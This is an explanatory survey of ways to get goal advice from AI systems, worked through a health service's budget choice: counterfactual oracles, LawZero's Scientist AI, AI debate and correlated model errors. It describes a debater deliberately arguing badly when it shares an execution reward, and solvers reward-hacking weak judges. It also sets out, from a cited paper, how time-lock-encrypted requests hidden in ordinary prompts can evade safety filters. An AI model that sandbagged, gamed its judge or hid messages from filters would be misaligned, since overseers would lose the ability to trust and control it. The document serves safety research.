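### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

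Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a "counterfactual oracle" to deal with this. People usually read its answer, but only after the system has shut down with no reward. On rare, random occasions the answer stays hidden, and an automatic process waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. The reward is

reward = I × S(outcome, answer),

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it. S is a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score for reporting the true average. One such rule is minus the squared error. If waits are equally likely to fall by 10 weeks or by 20, a forecast of 15 has an expected score of −25, while a forecast of 10 has −50.

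The system gets no reward when people read its answer, so it cannot gain by influencing them. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, a 2019 post by Armstrong, says the design also works for a sequence predictor with no reward function. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* explains that it works because the hidden answers are training examples chosen at random. As long as the system can't predict which answers will stay hidden, good behaviour on those should carry over to the rest.

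Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast was public, the company made 70% of its normal profit plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would normally make 6 made 7.8 if the forecast was 6. After training, the error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but the error on public ones did not, because the network had learned to forecast the profits companies would make if nobody read its forecasts. For the company in the example, the correct public forecast was 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

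Heitzig objects that this is the wrong world to predict, because nobody in it reads the answer. How much this matters depends on the question. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people want to act on warnings of risk so that they don't come true. If the oracle forecasts that surgery will stop in March for lack of anaesthetists, the board can hire some and keep surgery going. But if the board plans to publish a forecast of the new clinic's success, it needs to know how specialists will respond to the forecast.

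The design also needs questions whose answers somebody can grade against an outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment when the answer stays hidden. A question about priorities, such as whether waiting lists should come before rare diseases, has no outcome to grade the answer against.

Their other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, comes closer to giving advice about goals. It picks from a short list of safe answers, and people read its pick. For example, a funder choosing a research project could pay for both the oracle's pick and a randomly chosen one, then reward the oracle according to how much better its pick did. The funder could judge this entirely subjectively. But the oracle's reward then depends on what happens after people follow its advice, which is the stake that the counterfactual oracle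 avoids. An adviser trained this way would gain by recommending whichever aim impressed the board soonest.

Even the counterfactual design may not produce a system that ignores the effects of its answers. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that such a system would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and that researchers do not know how to make it more likely through training.

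### LawZero's Scientist AI

LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, has proposed a way to build an adviser with no stake in the outcome. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that current training can give a model goals that nobody intended, because the model first imitates people and is then rewarded for pleasing them. The proposed alternative, Scientist AI, is a predictor that takes a statement and some context and returns a probability. It differs from current models in its data and its training.

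Before training, software would label every record as either a fact or a claim. Facts would be direct measurements, proofs and program outputs. Nearly everything else would be labeled a claim, with a source and a date. If a drug company claimed in a 2025 brochure that a drug adds two years of life, the system would learn only that the company made this claim in that brochure, which is true whether or not the drug works.

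The system still has to estimate whether the drug works. Whenever a record says that somebody claimed X, training makes the system consider "X is true" as one possible explanation. If the company claimed that the drug works, another explanation might be that it wanted to sell more of it. If the single hypothesis that the drug works explains hospital records, trials and rival companies' papers, the system should give it a high probability. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes this as learning from human text by explaining it instead of imitating it. To get the system's own estimate, the board would enter the statement "The drug adds two years of life". Asking what a doctor would say about the drug would only produce a forecast of the doctor's words.

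The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from a set of starting beliefs after the data have updated them. The predictor can answer directly, or it can average over possible explanations that another component, the Explainer, proposes. The two methods should agree, because by the law of total probability

P(X) = sum over z of P(z) × P(X given z),

where z stands for each possible explanation or circumstance. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the health service can hire enough surgeons. Waits have an 80% chance of falling by ten weeks if it can and a 30% chance if it can't. The overall chance is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. If the predictor's direct answer were 75%, training would penalise the inconsistency. *Latent Coherence* (2026) notes that a predictor that breaks this law gives answers that depend on how somebody breaks down the question.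 A board member could exploit that by choosing a breakdown that favoured one aim.

### Training that ignores consequences

In consequence-invariant training, the developer trains the predictor on a fixed set of records, and nothing that happens after people use its answers may affect its score. The developer also may not try several versions and keep the one that led to the best results. Decoupled approval also keeps an action's effects out of its reward, but it still uses a supervisor's rating, whereas consequence-invariant training doesn't use anyone's approval.

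A new predictor can learn from records of later events, so next year's adviser could learn how this year's purchasing went, even though this year's adviser gained nothing from it. Buyers could still undo some of the protection of having an adviser with no stake in the outcome by trying several predictors and keeping whichever one gave them the fewest problems that year.

Bengio and colleagues define the property mathematically. The training process must work in the same way after any swap of possible futures that leaves the past and the starting probabilities unchanged. A score that favoured one future over an equally likely one would fail this test.

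A marker that moves left or right along a line illustrates the definition of a consequence-invariant predictor. The predictor announces a chance between 25% and 75% that the marker will move right, and that becomes the true chance. A predictor that only had to be accurate could steer the marker to position 10 by announcing 75% whenever the marker was to the left of 10 and 25% whenever it was to the right. A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this, because any pull towards 10 on one side of the line has to be matched by an equal pull towards −10 on the other. It could still steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image.

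The protection depends on how many such symmetries exist, which Bengio and colleagues leave open. There may be no useful symmetry between shorter waits and treatment for rare diseases. Bengio and colleagues also require only the training, not the predictor itself, to be consequence-invariant, because a half-trained predictor will make lopsided errors.

A system that makes self-fulfilling forecasts still needs a way to choose among them. In Scientist AI, the predictor estimates what would follow from announcing each number, and separate software picks a number that would remain correct once announced. If several would, the software follows a rule that people can audit, such as choosing the one with the lowest risk of harm. Heitzig would remove the choice by reporting a range. In simple cases, the range runs from the forecast for when nothing is announced to the figure reached by repeatedly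 correcting the forecast. For the fictional company that normally makes 6, the range would be 6 to 10.5. Reporting a range is less helpful to a board that has to set a budget, but it avoids selecting one of the possible outcomes for the board.

### What the safety theorem proves

A predictor might still come out of training dangerous by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove that

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

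A guardrail withholds any answer that the predictor itself estimates to be too risky. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with this guardrail, using it would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a set amount compared with giving no answers. If randomly initialised predictors were grouped by how far their answers are from the training target, R would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

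The proof is simple algebra if C is assumed to have a limit, so the argument depends on C and R being small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because the harms they have in mind require many errors that fit together. Their example is a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's messages. To harm 100 users through 100 critical messages each, it would have to pass 10,000 harmful messages as safe. If one predictor in 100 made each error, independently of the others, the share making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

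They caution that the theorem does not assume errors are independent, and real errors often share a cause. A predictor that mistook despair for dark humour might miss thousands of warnings, which could make R far larger than in the example. They expect C to be small because training contains no signal about which predictors cause harm, but dangerous predictors might happen to share a feature that training favours.

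Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Testers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them would not show that R is small. The argument also assumes that the starting beliefs and the data are neutral, and that a perfect predictor would be safe enough over a long series of answers.

The theorem concerns harms that take many coordinated errors or very large ones, so it leaves out an important risk for the health service, where the board's choice may depend on a single forecast. If the predictor gives the rare-disease programme a 40% chance of success when the evidence supports 60%, that error alone could decide the vote.

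Bengio and colleagues also exclude deliberate misuse, agents that use the predictor as a component, groups of interacting predictors, and mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They specify what the labelling software must do but have not completed an algorithm for it. A model might also hold information that it never puts into words, a problem they claim to solve only in part. People also have to decide what counts as harm.

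The paper reports no experiments but proposes several. Some would check whether a predictor gives consistent answers to paraphrases and whether it distinguishes "X" from "someone said X". Another would retrain an existing language model with the new method and see whether it became safer. LawZero has published an experiment on a different question. Researchers disturbed the internal activity of ordinary language models while the models processed a sentence, and the models could easily identify which sentence was affected, often with perfect accuracy. Developers have used one of these disturbances during training, so a model might be able to tell when it is being trained. That would matter for any attempt to judge a predictor by its behavior during training.

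*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about an earlier version of the proposal, questions whether a system can learn what causes what without acting. If patients who have operations sooner recover better, this may be because hospitals treat healthier patients first. A trial could settle the question, but the adviser doesn't have to run it. Bengio and colleagues would let separate, auditable software gather information, and the adviser can also learn from recorded results of other people's experiments. It would probably learn more slowly than an adviser that could design its own trials.

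### From a forecast to a recommendation

Even with perfect predictions, the board would still have to weigh 20,000 operations against a year of treatment for 250 patients with rare diseases. Rare diseases should come first only if treating one of those patients for a year is worth more than 80 operations, and no amount of data about the patients can determine whether it is.

LawZero makes this gap a design principle. In its summary of the project, it writes that scientific theories describe "what is, as opposed to prescribe what ought to be", and Scientist AI is supposed to do the same. The labelling software would turn "Red is the best colour" into a record that a particular person said so. It would presumably treat "Waiting lists should come first" in the same way. Bengio and colleagues take no position on whether moral claims can be true, and they don't guarantee that the system would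 converge on the moral truth if there is one.

One way around this is to have the predictor forecast what people would choose instead of recommending an aim. The board could ask, "If we spent three months hearing from doctors and from both groups of patients, which aim would we choose?" The predictor could give a probability for each answer. The health service could train it in the same way as the counterfactual oracle. For a few questions chosen at random, it would hide the forecast, hold the hearings and score the forecast against the vote.

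But somebody has to write the predictor's question, and that involves choosing values. Suppose the predictor expects the board to prioritize waiting lists after reflection, and a random sample of residents to prioritize rare diseases. The aim then depends on whose reflection counts. The health service could include future patients' interests, or give extra weight to people who would otherwise go untreated, but a forecast can't settle whether it should.

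The conditions under which the board chooses also matter. It might choose rare diseases after meeting a child who has one, but waiting lists after reading a table of costs. Some people would say the meeting helped the board understand what was at stake, and others that it distracted the board from 20,000 people it never met. An AI that helps the board reflect may also persuade it, so anyone asking the question would have to specify what kinds of help are acceptable.

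Reflection also has no natural end point. The board might favour waiting lists after a week, rare diseases after three months and a compromise after a year. A short period favours the opinions members already hold, while a very long one might change the members so much that today's board would reject their conclusions. If their views never settled, the choice of end date would determine the aim.

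Even an accurate forecast of what the board would choose does not show what it should choose, unless the board accepts that it ought to follow its own considered judgement. Many people would accept that, but it is another value judgement. The forecast could also fulfil itself, because a board told that it would come to favour waiting lists might skip the hearings and vote for them.

The predictor can still give conditional advice, such as "There is a 70% chance that a panel of 50 residents would choose rare diseases after three months of hearings." This is useful if the board has openly chosen the panel and the length of the hearings before seeing any forecasts.

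### Can judgement be a separate component?

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) criticises an earlier version of Scientist AI. The researchers prove several theorems about filters, which are programs that try to block harmful requests to a model or harmful answers from it. They conclude that an AI can't be made safe by having one system do the thinking and another judge what is harmful.

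Theorems 1 and 4 rely on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set but slow to solve. One kind starts with a number and squares it many times, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number n. With n = 77 and a starting number of 2, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Somebody who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power of 1,024, and 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 60, so the answer is 2 to the power of 4, or 16. Cryptographers believe, but have not proved, that when n is enormous, anybody who doesn't know its factors has to do every squaring in turn.

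Theorem 1 states that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is an attacker and a model for which no filter much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The attacker encrypts a harmful request so that reading it requires solving a time-lock puzzle. Language models use random numbers to choose among likely next words, so the attacker uses one to generate an ordinary-looking prompt, with the encrypted request in place of those numbers. The model receiving the prompt works backwards from the words to the numbers, solves the puzzle and follows the request. The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, and the full proof assumes that the repeated-squaring kind is secure.

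Theorem 4 makes the same assumption but hides the message in the model's answers. For any model, there is a second model of similar speed and a standard of harm by which the second model's answers are harmful, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model, because the puzzle is too hard for any efficient filter to solve. Only the standard of harm, which represents what happens in the real world, can decode the message.

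These models are artificial. Theorem 1 requires a model that searches its users' word choices for coded instructions. Theorem 4 requires a world that responds to a code in the answer, whereas any harm to patients from a real purchasing plan would come from the purchases. Ball and colleagues accept that their models may be contrived, but note that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks. In 2016, thieves used one to steal more than $60 million on the Ethereum blockchain. Still, the theorems show only that such models can exist, not that ordinary training is likely to produce one.

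The theorems also apply only in part to goal advice, because a goal adviser is not mainly a filter. When the board asks which aim should come first, the adviser does not have to find a message that a more powerful AI has hidden. "Judgement" in the theorems means recognising harm, not deciding how many operations one patient's treatment is worth. The theorems become relevant if the adviser has to vet the executor's plans or relies on the executor's account of what each aim would involve. They also concern filters that cannot inspect the model's internal workings, so a health service with full access to its executor would have other options.

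Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper does not discuss these theorems, but it suggests a reply. Ball and colleagues show that a dangerous model can exist, while Bengio and colleagues argue that their training would rarely produce one, and both claims can be true. This reply helps if the adviser is itself a Scientist AI, but it helps less if a Scientist AI has to guard an executor trained in the ordinary way. The guardrail could withhold approval in uncertain cases, but if it cannot distinguish harmful plans from innocent ones, it has to approve both or block both.

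Ball and colleagues also ask why anyone would use an untrusted AI if the trustworthy one guarding it is just as capable. Bengio's side can answer that the predictor only estimates probabilities, and something else still has to place the orders. Finally, Ball and colleagues object that trying an action is sometimes the only way to find out whether it is harmful. The board could run a small pilot before committing the whole 100 million and add the results to the next adviser's records, so the adviser would not have to act.

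## Debate between AI advisers

LawZero's disinterested predictor is still only a proposal, so a health service that wants advice on its aims today has to get it from AI systems that may be biased. Debate is a way to use such systems. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes it as "a scheme for safely receiving advice from highly capable AI systems". Two AI systems argue for different answers before a judge, who may know less than either of them. Each gains only by winning, so if one hides something, the other has a reason to reveal it.

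### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out five steps:

1. Both AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each gives its answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training makes both systems better at winning.

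Debate was intended mainly as a training method. After training, the health service could ask for an answer without a debate, since a system that has learned to expect an opponent should already give the answer it can best defend. The board could still hold live debates on its most important questions.

Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, each debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

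Suppose the board asks whether waiting lists or rare diseases should come first. One adviser chooses waiting lists, because that would help 20,000 people rather than 250. The second adviser chooses rare diseases and says that 40 of those 250 people will die within a year without treatment, whereas people on the waiting lists will get their operations eventually. The first adviser replies that the manufacturer already gives those 40 patients the drug free of charge. The second then produces a letter showing that the free supply ends in June. The board can settle this point just by reading the letter.

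A debater that changes the subject concedes the point. If the adviser for waiting lists had responded to the 40 deaths by saying that operations are easier to staff, it would have lost. The debate therefore follows a single line of argument, and two strong opponents should choose the line that the answer depends on. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a champion's move is good, but can count the score after two champions finish the game.

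### What a limited judge can decide

Complexity theory sorts problems by the computing resources needed to solve them. A judge working alone can settle questions that take a reasonable amount of time to work out, where "reasonable" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. A single adviser who supplies a proof can help the judge settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Irving and colleagues proved that two debaters who play perfectly can help the same judge settle far more, namely any question that a computer could answer using an amount of memory limited in the same way, however long it took. Computer scientists call this class of problems PSPACE.

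Their examples include counting prime numbers, and the same method would work for invoices. Suppose the health service paid 30,000 of its million invoices late, but an adviser claims it paid 31,000 late. The adviser has to give a separate figure for each half of the pile. If the two figures add up to 31,000, at least one of them is wrong, and the opponent points to it. The adviser then has to divide that half too. After about 20 divisions only one invoice remains, and the board looks at its date. The board has checked about 20 sums and one invoice instead of a million invoices. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) concludes that judging a debate may need very few human judgements, even for complex tasks.

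The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistakes, and Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy for debates judged by people. In their one experiment, the judge was a program that recognised handwritten digits from a few pixels. When two debaters competed to choose the pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

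Training also has to produce debaters that play well. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) proves that minimising each debater's worst-case losses is not enough. In the worst case, the debater that responds loses every round whatever it does. All its strategies are equally good by that standard, so the standard gives it no incentive to learn a better one.

### Why two advocates may find more than one neutral investigator

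Debate tests evidence that somebody has already found. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argued in *Advocates* that partisans can also be better at finding evidence. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates their model, in which a decider hires people to look for evidence but can't prove how hard they worked or what they found, so it can base their pay only on the decision it makes.

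Suppose the board will split the money equally unless it has evidence for one aim and none for the other. Looking for evidence on either aim costs an investigator 10 and succeeds half the time. The board offers one neutral investigator a fee of 40 if the evidence leads it to abandon the equal split. An investigator who looks into one aim has a 50% chance of the fee, so expects to earn 20, or 10 after costs. Looking into both aims doubles the cost but leaves the chance of the fee at 50%, because the board abandons the split only if exactly one search succeeds. The investigator therefore looks into only one aim, and raising the fee doesn't change that.

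Now suppose the board hires an advocate for each aim and pays 40 to whichever one gets the whole budget for their aim. An advocate who searches wins if that search succeeds and the opponent's fails, which has a 25% chance. The expected fee is 10, just enough to cover the cost, and the board gets both searches for an average of 20. In general, the fee has to be at least

cost of a search ÷ (p × (1 − p)),

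where p is the chance that a search succeeds.

Beniers and colleagues add that if evidence for waiting lists turns up early, the advocate for rare diseases can achieve an equal split at best, and so stops looking. The board could also pay for an equal split, but it would then sometimes pay an advocate who had done nothing. It can save money by having the advocates search one after the other, much as a finance ministry looks for cuts after a spending ministry has made its case. The process then takes longer or collects less evidence.

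The model applies only partly to AI. It assumes that advocates can't forge or hide evidence, but an AI debater might. A developer can also record every search an AI makes, so there is less need to reward the AI based on results, although the developer may still be unable to tell whether the AI searched thoroughly. Competition between persuaders doesn't always reveal more information, but Gentzkow and Kamenica derive a condition under which it always does.

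### False arguments that are too long to refute

The invoice method works because the opponent can find the half that contains the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which it can't. A debater claims that an enormous number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly test the number and learn that the claim is false, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors of such a number. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Its opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which one to challenge.

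This is an obfuscated argument. Such arguments have also arisen in experiments without anyone designing them. In the health service, an adviser might defend waiting lists with a very long cost model. The opposing adviser might know from similar projects that the model's total is too low, but be unable to find the faulty line.

The 2018 theory assumed that honest debaters could simulate an exponential number of steps, which is an impossible amount of work. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates in which the honest side needs far fewer steps, even if its opponent uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in enough detail for people to check, so people lose the advantage of following only a single line of argument.

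Prover-estimator debate keeps that advantage by giving the two sides different jobs. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims. The estimator gives the probability that each is true, without having to refute any of them. The prover then picks one, says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down further. This continues until a person can check what remains. The prover's reward grows with the estimator's error, but only if the prover named the direction of the error correctly.

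Suppose the cost model has ten sections, one of which is wrong, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can reject the model as a whole while giving each section a 90% chance of being right. The prover picks a section, which is probably sound, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover repeats this within that section, the next estimate is off by about 1 point. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding the mistake where nobody can find it.

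Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can do well on average against false arguments without using much more computing power than the prover. In the proof, the estimator's workload grows about eightfold for each extra claim in a round, so the prover has to break arguments into only a few claims at a time.

An honest prover can win only under two conditions. It has to know the right answer to every smaller claim, and its argument has to be stable, which means that

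chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × chance of error in any one part,

for some modest number ρ. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. In a chain of ten steps that must all be right, a 1% chance of error in each can add up to a 10% chance that the conclusion fails, so ρ is 10. The reward that the proof guarantees an honest prover shrinks quickly as ρ grows. With three rounds after the opening one, it is 1/256 for the drug studies and 1/10,000 for the chain.

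The procedure rejects every unstable argument, even a correct one. This protects the board from false arguments but may also deprive it of some true ones. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from a wrong definition of stability.

### Experiments with known answers

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises early experiments with language models, which gave mixed results. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the results. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) also found that judges became more accurate as debaters got better at winning. But Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate did not consistently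 beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had no extra information.

These researchers also compared debate with "consultancy", in which one AI argues for an answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that judges did worse with a consultant than with debate, but the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. An ordinary adviser recommends what it thinks best, so the comparison makes debate look better than it would against such an adviser.

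In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed this handicap. An AI gave its own answer to a programming or logic problem, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. They tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, and scored the judge on recognising both right and wrong answers. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings, including Claude Opus 4.5 judging Claude Opus 4.6, and made no significant difference in the other two.

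The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish this as a rule. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, so a health service might get most of the benefit of a debate by asking another AI for one critical review.

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct people's existing beliefs. They recruited 507 people and chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few know well. By design, about half the participants began with a false general belief about their subject. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, making three short statements for each. The table gives the share of correct answers before and after the debate.

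| Judge and procedure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One person reading a debate | 41% | 58% |
| A group of people reading a debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |
| One person questioning a single consultant | 51% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 reading a debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 reading a debate | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, reading a debate | 72% | 48% |

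The changes for the consultant and for Claude Sonnet 4 were not statistically significant. People who read a debate started below the 50% expected from guessing and ended only a little above it. Their low starting point gave them more room to improve than people who questioned a consultant. Voting gave the best results. Discussing the debate in a group added nothing, which suggests that board members could record their own views straight after a debate instead of seeking a consensus.

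A debater's style can also sway judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In some debates, one side used jargon, padding or logical fallacies, or tried to fix an early impression in the judges' minds. These styles moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The estimates for individual styles were too uncertain to be statistically significant.

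The researchers kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the effect in ordinary debates may be smaller. But training debaters to win selects in a similar way, because it rewards whatever sways the judge.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a solver trained on the known answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak for much longer with a critic.

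In preliminary runs, the critic soon won almost every debate by writing at great length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to between 50 and 150 words, which sometimes left it too little room to explain a real mistake. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Such a critic could persuade a board to reject a good aim.

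### Questions without an answer key

The researchers in all these experiments knew the right answers, but nobody has an answer key for whether waiting lists should come before rare diseases. An adviser that recommends waiting lists isn't lying, so its opponent can't refute the recommendation the way it refuted the claim about the free drug. Even after reading the letter, the board has to decide whether preventing 40 deaths matters more than 20,000 earlier operations. If both advisers argue perfectly, the debate leads to the answer the judge would accept after hearing the best arguments on each side. That answer is true if the question is factual and the judge is reliable, but if the question is about priorities, the answer depends on the judge's values, including any prejudices.

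Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, held debates on 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. They recorded which side each of four models favoured, then told the model that the judge had a personality likely to favour the other side, and asked which side it wanted to defend. The models often switched to the judge's likely side, but rarely switched when they had no description of the judge.

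The actual judge was another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, instructed to be objective. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the side they had originally favoured, which gives some support to the idea that lying is harder. But when the debaters spoke in turn, the judge significantly favoured the second speaker in most pairings. So a board whose advocates investigate one after the other should still have them present their cases simultaneously.

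The judge also tended to choose the same side of a dilemma regardless of which debater argued for it, with an average agreement of about 85% across repeated debates. Carro and colleagues think the judge's existing views played a substantial part, though that side may usually have had the better arguments. The study can't show whether debate improved the judge's moral judgements, because it had no correct answers to compare them with. The models it used are also old by now.

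One response is to have the advisers debate only the facts that bear on the choice, such as how many patients would die or whether the region can hire enough surgeons. Debate has the strongest experimental support on questions of this kind, and later results can show which side was right. But somebody has to choose which facts to debate, and the board would still have to weigh one group of patients against the other.

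The advisers could instead debate what the board would endorse after three months of hearings, the question suggested earlier for a predictor. A debater could support its case with evidence, such as past votes in favour of the worst-off patients. But a board that judges debates about its own future views will probably favour the debater that describes it most flatteringly, and the models in the 2025 experiment readily adapted to their judge. An outside panel could judge instead, since flattering descriptions of the board would be less likely to sway it.

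Debate can also leave the verdict to the board, which would hear the best case for each aim and then make its own choice. If one adviser dwelt on waiting times and left out the patients who would get no treatment, its opponent would mention them. The board would also learn where the advisers disagree about facts and where they disagree only about what matters more. Style could still sway the board, and the developer would still need a way to reward the debaters. It could reward them for pointing out relevant facts that their opponent omitted and somebody can confirm, instead of for winning the board's vote.

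Combining this use of debate with debates on the disputed facts seems the most defensible approach for goal advice. It uses debate for what the experiments have tested, and it doesn't assume the winner's values are correct. It works better if the debaters can choose their own answers, as Irving and colleagues allow. Either could then propose clearing the longest waits and spending the rest on rare diseases, which an advocate assigned one side would have no reason to suggest. Two debaters built on the same model might still overlook the same option.

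### Whether debaters can also carry out the goal

Irving and colleagues' debate method allows debaters to act. For a system that acts in the world, they propose a separate debate about each action during training, after which the system can act without debating. The method requires the debaters' interests to conflict, and a shared reward for execution can prevent that conflict.

Suppose winning the debate is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, and both debaters are copies of the AI that will run the purchasing. As before, that AI expects a reward of 0.95 if the board chooses waiting lists and 0.60 if it chooses rare diseases. The debater for rare diseases therefore gets a total of 1.60 if it wins and 0.95 if it loses, so it still tries to win. If the developer triples the reward for execution, the same debater gets 2.80 if it wins and 2.85 if it loses, so it does better by deliberately arguing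 badly. The board would see the debater for waiting lists win what looked like a fair debate.

The debaters can therefore also carry out goals, as long as their training as debaters never uses the reward for execution. The method that Farquhar and colleagues used on their programming model separates rewards this way. An executor could even be a useful debater, since it has information about what things cost and what went wrong last year.

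The health service could also invite two rival suppliers to debate, each arguing for the aim it would be paid to carry out. Each would gain by exposing the other's false promises. But neither would gain by suggesting that the money go to preventing illness if they wouldn't be hired to do it. To hear that suggestion, the board would need at least one adviser that wasn't competing for the contract.

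## Whether two AI systems are independent

Rival suppliers in a debate can expose each other's false promises, but only if they don't both believe them. A separate adviser has the same limitation. If it shares a false belief with the executor, the board hears that belief twice and probably trusts it more. Such a shared mistake is called a correlated failure when both systems make it at the same time because of a common cause, such as the same training data.

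### How many mistakes a second system exposes

Suppose the adviser makes 1,000 yes-or-no claims, such as "The region can hire 200 surgeons by June", and 100 of them are wrong. The executor checks every claim before spending any money, and it is also wrong 10% of the time. If the two systems err independently, the executor will repeat about 10 of the adviser's 100 mistakes and expose the other 90 by disagreeing. If they make exactly the same mistakes, the executor will expose none.

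Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for cases between these extremes:

chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. When both error rates are 10%, the formula simplifies to 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation between errors | Mistakes the two systems share | Adviser's mistakes that the executor exposes |
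|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45 |
| 0.8 | 82 | 18 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

A second system whose mistakes differ more from the adviser's can still be a worse checker, because it may also make more of them. Suppose the board replaces a checker whose mistakes have a correlation of 0.5 with the adviser's with one that has a correlation of 0.2 but is wrong 30% of the time. The new checker shares 57 mistakes with the adviser, slightly more than the old one did. It also disputes about 240 correct claims, which somebody has to investigate.

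### How similar language models' mistakes are

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure how far agreement exceeds what accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

Two independent models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions should agree on 82% of them, since both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. If they agree on 91%, that is 9 points more than expected out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives each possible answer, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

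Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models, comparing models of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models answering four-option questions, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The rate was about 2 percentage points higher when the models shared a developer, and more than 5 points higher with a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

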